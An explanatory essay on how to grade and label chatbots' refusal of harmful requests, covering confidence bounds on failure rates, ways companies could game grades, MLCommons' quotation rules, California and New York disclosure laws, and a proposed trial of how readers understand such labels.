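Suppose a lightly tested chatbot gave no unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, and a heavily tested one gave 10 unsafe answers to 10,000 such requests. Ranking them by observed failure rate puts the lightly tested chatbot first, with 0 percent against 0.1 percent. Ranking them by the upper 95% bound on the failure rate reverses the order, because the bounds are about 3 percent (by the rule of three) and 0.17 percent.

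Either order could be wrong. If the lightly tested chatbot also failed on 0.1 percent of requests, it would pass all 100 test prompts about 90 percent of the time. If it failed on 1 percent, it would still pass them all about 37 percent of the time.

A grader could handle this in three ways. The table uses an invented scale that grades a failure rate of up to 0.2 percent "Very Good", up to 1 percent "Good", up to 5 percent "Fair" and anything higher "Poor".

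| Design | Lightly tested chatbot | Heavily tested chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence rating beside the grade | Very Good, evidence limited | Very Good, evidence strong |
| Grade computed from the bound | Fair | Very Good |
| Grade withheld below 1,500 prompts | Not enough evidence to grade | Very Good |

An evidence rating beside the safety grade lets readers distinguish a product that did well in a small test from one that did badly in a large test. The rating can also cover weaknesses other than sample size. But readers may ignore it or, especially if it is a letter, mistake it for a second safety grade. A company can game this design by printing "Very Good" in large type and the rating in small type, or raise the rating with little effort by adding near-copies of its test prompts. Hurried readers lose the most. Publishers who rate their own evidence honestly also lose, because competitors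 who print no rating will probably seem more trustworthy.

Computing the grade from the bound makes the word itself account for uncertainty. It also gives companies a reason to pay for larger tests, since a chatbot with no failures would need 59 prompts for "Fair", 299 for "Good" and 1,497 for "Very Good". But "Fair" would then have two meanings. A chatbot with 250 failures in 10,000 prompts has a bound of about 2.8 percent and would get the same grade as the one with no failures in 100, although testers have good evidence of a problem with the first chatbot and almost no evidence about the second.

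A company could game the bound by adding easy prompts. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10 of 1,000 difficult prompts. Its bound is about 1.7 percent, which earns "Fair". If the company adds 9,000 prompts that any chatbot would refuse, the result becomes 10 failures in 10,000 and the grade rises to "Very Good". The heavily tested chatbot could have gotten its record this way. Graders can prevent this by fixing the mix of prompts in advance and calculating a separate bound for each hazard.

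Repeating a test privately is harder to detect. A chatbot that fails on 1 percent of requests has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 299 prompts without a failure. If the company runs 14 such tests on new prompts and publishes only the best result, it has about a 51 percent chance of publishing a perfect one. Requiring companies to register each test before running it would help, as it does in medicine.

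This design mainly disadvantages small developers, who can't afford thousands of checked answers, and speakers of languages with few test prompts. A chatbot might be as safe in Welsh as in English and still get a lower grade in Welsh because the test was smaller.

Withholding the grade below a minimum amount of evidence is the easiest rule to explain, and it leaves advertisers with nothing to quote. But the cut-off is sharp, and one more clean answer would take a chatbot from no grade at 1,499 to the best available grade at 1,500. A company that expects a bad result could avoid a grade by giving testers too little access, while another could reach the minimum with reworded copies of the same questions. Small developers and speakers of less common languages would again be at a disadvantage. Parents might also take "not enough evidence" to mean that the product had failed, or that nobody had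 found anything wrong with it.

Combining the three designs seems better than using any one alone. A grader could withhold the grade when there are very few tests, compute it from the bound when there are enough, and use the evidence rating only for weaknesses the bound leaves out, such as unrealistic prompts. That way, sample size wouldn't count against a chatbot in both the grade and the evidence rating. The lightly tested chatbot would get no grade, which is less misleading than "Very Good" or "Fair". The combined rule takes longer to explain than any single design, but most readers would need only its result.

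### A sample label

The label below is for an invented chatbot and uses the combined design. The tester is invented too.

| HomeChat 2.1 | Refusing harmful requests: Good |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Limited (the lower of two levels), because testers wrote the requests themselves instead of taking them from real use. |
| Tests run | 10,000 different harmful requests, one try each. The chatbot gave 10 unsafe answers. The true rate for similar requests is probably below 4 in 1,000. |
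| Other chatbots | 18 of the 20 chatbots tested did about this well. This test does not show which of the 18 is safest. |
| Not tested | Long conversations, languages other than English, privacy, manipulation. |
| Tester | Example Lab. The developer paid for the test but did not choose the requests. |
| Date | Tested in November 2026. Review by February 2027. |

The heading names the behaviour that the test measured, because "Safety: Good" would also cover privacy and manipulation. The line about other chatbots warns of saturation without using the term. The line about the tester includes who paid for the test, which readers are unlikely to guess from a laboratory's name.

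The chatbot has the same record as the heavily tested one, but its grade is "Good" rather than "Very Good" because the judge model may have missed some unsafe answers. Suppose people read every answer the judge flagged and confirmed 10 as unsafe. They also read 2,000 randomly chosen answers that the judge had passed and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, the judge could still have missed failures in up to about 0.15 percent of the answers it passed. Adding this to the bound of 0.17 percent gives a rough limit of 0.32 percent, which is too high for "Very Good". If people had read only 200 of the passed answers, the limit would have been about 1.7 percent and the grade "Fair".

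The label does not need to show any of that arithmetic. It could link to the calculation, the full list of untested risks and a random sample of the answers, much as the medical facts boxes summarize trials that a doctor can look up. On a phone, the heading and the "Evidence" and "Not tested" lines should appear without a tap, since they are most likely to change a decision.

The label still has weaknesses. The "Not tested" list could go on for pages, so someone has to choose the four most important items. A developer with influence over the tester would want "manipulation" left out. A standard list for each kind of product, such as chatbots for children, would leave less room for such influence.

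### What remains when someone quotes the grade

Most people will come across a grade in an advertisement, a headline or a conversation. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* are meant to control some of these mentions. A company that states its overall grade must also state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, and the system tested. A footnote must include the date the company retrieved the result and a trademark notice.

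The rules also allow a company to compare its official result only with others from the same version and language of the benchmark, and not with results from other organizations' tests. The company may combine several results into a composite score, but it must explain how and may not present the composite as official.

These rules are useful because they stop a company from quoting an English grade as if it covered French, or an old version as if it were current. But an advertisement can follow all of them without giving the number of prompts, the interval or the hazards the test left out. The date is also a weak guide to a result's age, because a company could have retrieved an old result yesterday.

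MLCommons also forbids anyone to publish results from its practice tests. This prevents a company from running the practice version many times and advertising the best score, but it also prevents an outside researcher from publishing a practice result that casts doubt on an official grade. Developers may use the practice tests to adjust their systems before the official test, and the online practice version uses the same private judges as the official one. A high official grade may therefore partly reflect preparation for this test, which the required wording doesn't mention.

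No rule of this kind will make headline writers add a footnote, so a designer should assume that they will quote only the grade. If the label has a separate evidence rating, the headline will call the lightly tested chatbot "Very Good" and omit the warning. If the grade is based on the bound, the quoted grade already includes the penalty for a small test. If the grade is withheld, there is no grade to quote, though an advertiser could still write "no failures in independent tests".

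Publishers could also make the shortest version harder to cut by supplying a sentence for journalists. The sample label could come with this one: "Good at refusing harmful requests in English (Example Lab, November 2026)." It fits in a caption and includes the scope, the tester and the date. It leaves out the sample size, but the bound already accounts for that. It also leaves out the warning about saturation, so a company could still use the sentence to suggest that its product beats 17 others that did equally well.

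### What the law requires developers to publish

California law already requires some of the facts on the sample label. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), approved in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. According to DLA Piper (2025), by the time they release a model, they must publish its release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers, which ZwillGen defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a model card or system card.

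New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires nearly the same items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes comparable duties, but the information goes to regulators rather than the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

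The table compares the sample label with MLCommons' rules for quoting a grade and with the items in the Californian and New York reports.

| Line on the label | MLCommons' quotation rules | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | Not required | Not listed |
| Whether the test separates products | Not required | Not listed |
| Untested areas | Only the language of the test | Not listed, though reports give supported languages and intended uses |
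| Tester | Name of the benchmark | Role of outside evaluators, for large developers |
| Date | Date of retrieval | Release date of the model |

A large developer could therefore publish everything on the list without telling readers whether a test used 100 prompts or 10,000. The required assessments also concern catastrophic risks, which have little to do with what a parent wants to know about a homework chatbot. These duties apply to developers, so they don't require an independent grader to explain its grades.

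The laws could still improve labels indirectly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving government the means to verify it. Verification is the less developed part. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the state has created a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but doesn't require developers to have an audit. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory.

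Developers could help graders a good deal by adding four facts about each result to the required reports: the number of different prompts, the number of failures, who judged the answers and which languages the test covered. Any competent tester already has these facts. Disclosing them would not reveal the prompts, so it should create little risk of helping attackers or letting other developers train on the test.

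### A test of comprehension and choice

A publisher should try a label on ordinary readers before putting it on products. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the grade alone, one of the three designs or the full sample label, and let them look back at it while answering questions. For the sample label, the questions could be:

- Could the true failure rate be 2 in 1,000? (Yes.)
- Did the testers find that the chatbot protects private information? (No, they did not test this.)
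- Is this chatbot safer than the other 17 that did about as well? (The test can't show this.)
- Does "limited" describe the chatbot or the tests? (The tests.)

Researchers should set a pass mark in advance. A reasonable one might be 80 percent of readers answering each question correctly, with separate results for people who are less comfortable with numbers. Researchers should also count each kind of mistake separately, because reading "not tested" as a pass is more dangerous than reading it as a failure.

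Participants who answer correctly may still make bad decisions, so the trial also needs a choice with a known best answer. Researchers could create a pool of simulated chatbots and tell participants that half fail on 0.1 percent of requests and half on 3 percent. For each chatbot, a participant either takes a certain £1.50 or accepts the chatbot and receives £2 if it is one of the safer ones and nothing otherwise. Accepting pays more on average when the chance that the chatbot is one of the safer ones exceeds 75 percent.

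| Test result | Chance that the chatbot is one of the safer ones | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 20 prompts | 64% | Take the money |
| 0 failures in 100 prompts | 95% | Accept the chatbot |
| 10 failures in 10,000 prompts | Almost 100% | Accept the chatbot |

People trust too much if they accept the chatbot with 20 prompts and too little if they reject the one with 100. The surveys of trust in health statistics couldn't separate these two errors.

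This game would also expose a weakness in the stricter designs. A grader that requires at least 1,500 prompts would print "not enough evidence to grade" for both of the smaller tests, and many people would probably reject a chatbot that has a 95 percent chance of being safe. But if only 1 in 10 chatbots in the pool were safe, the same clean test of 100 prompts would leave only a 68 percent chance that the chatbot is safe, and people would be right to reject it. Researchers should run the game with more than one pool, since nobody knows which is closer to the real market.

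A separate trial should test whether people pass on the evidence when they quote the label. One group could read the label and write a single sentence of advice to a friend, and a second group could face the same choices after seeing only that sentence. If the second group does no better than people who saw the grade alone, the advice did not convey the evidence.

A test with about 400 people per version would usually detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of good choices. The label should pass only if it improves choices overall without making people reject more of the chatbots they ought to accept. If it raises quiz scores but doesn't change choices, the designers should revise it before putting it on a product.
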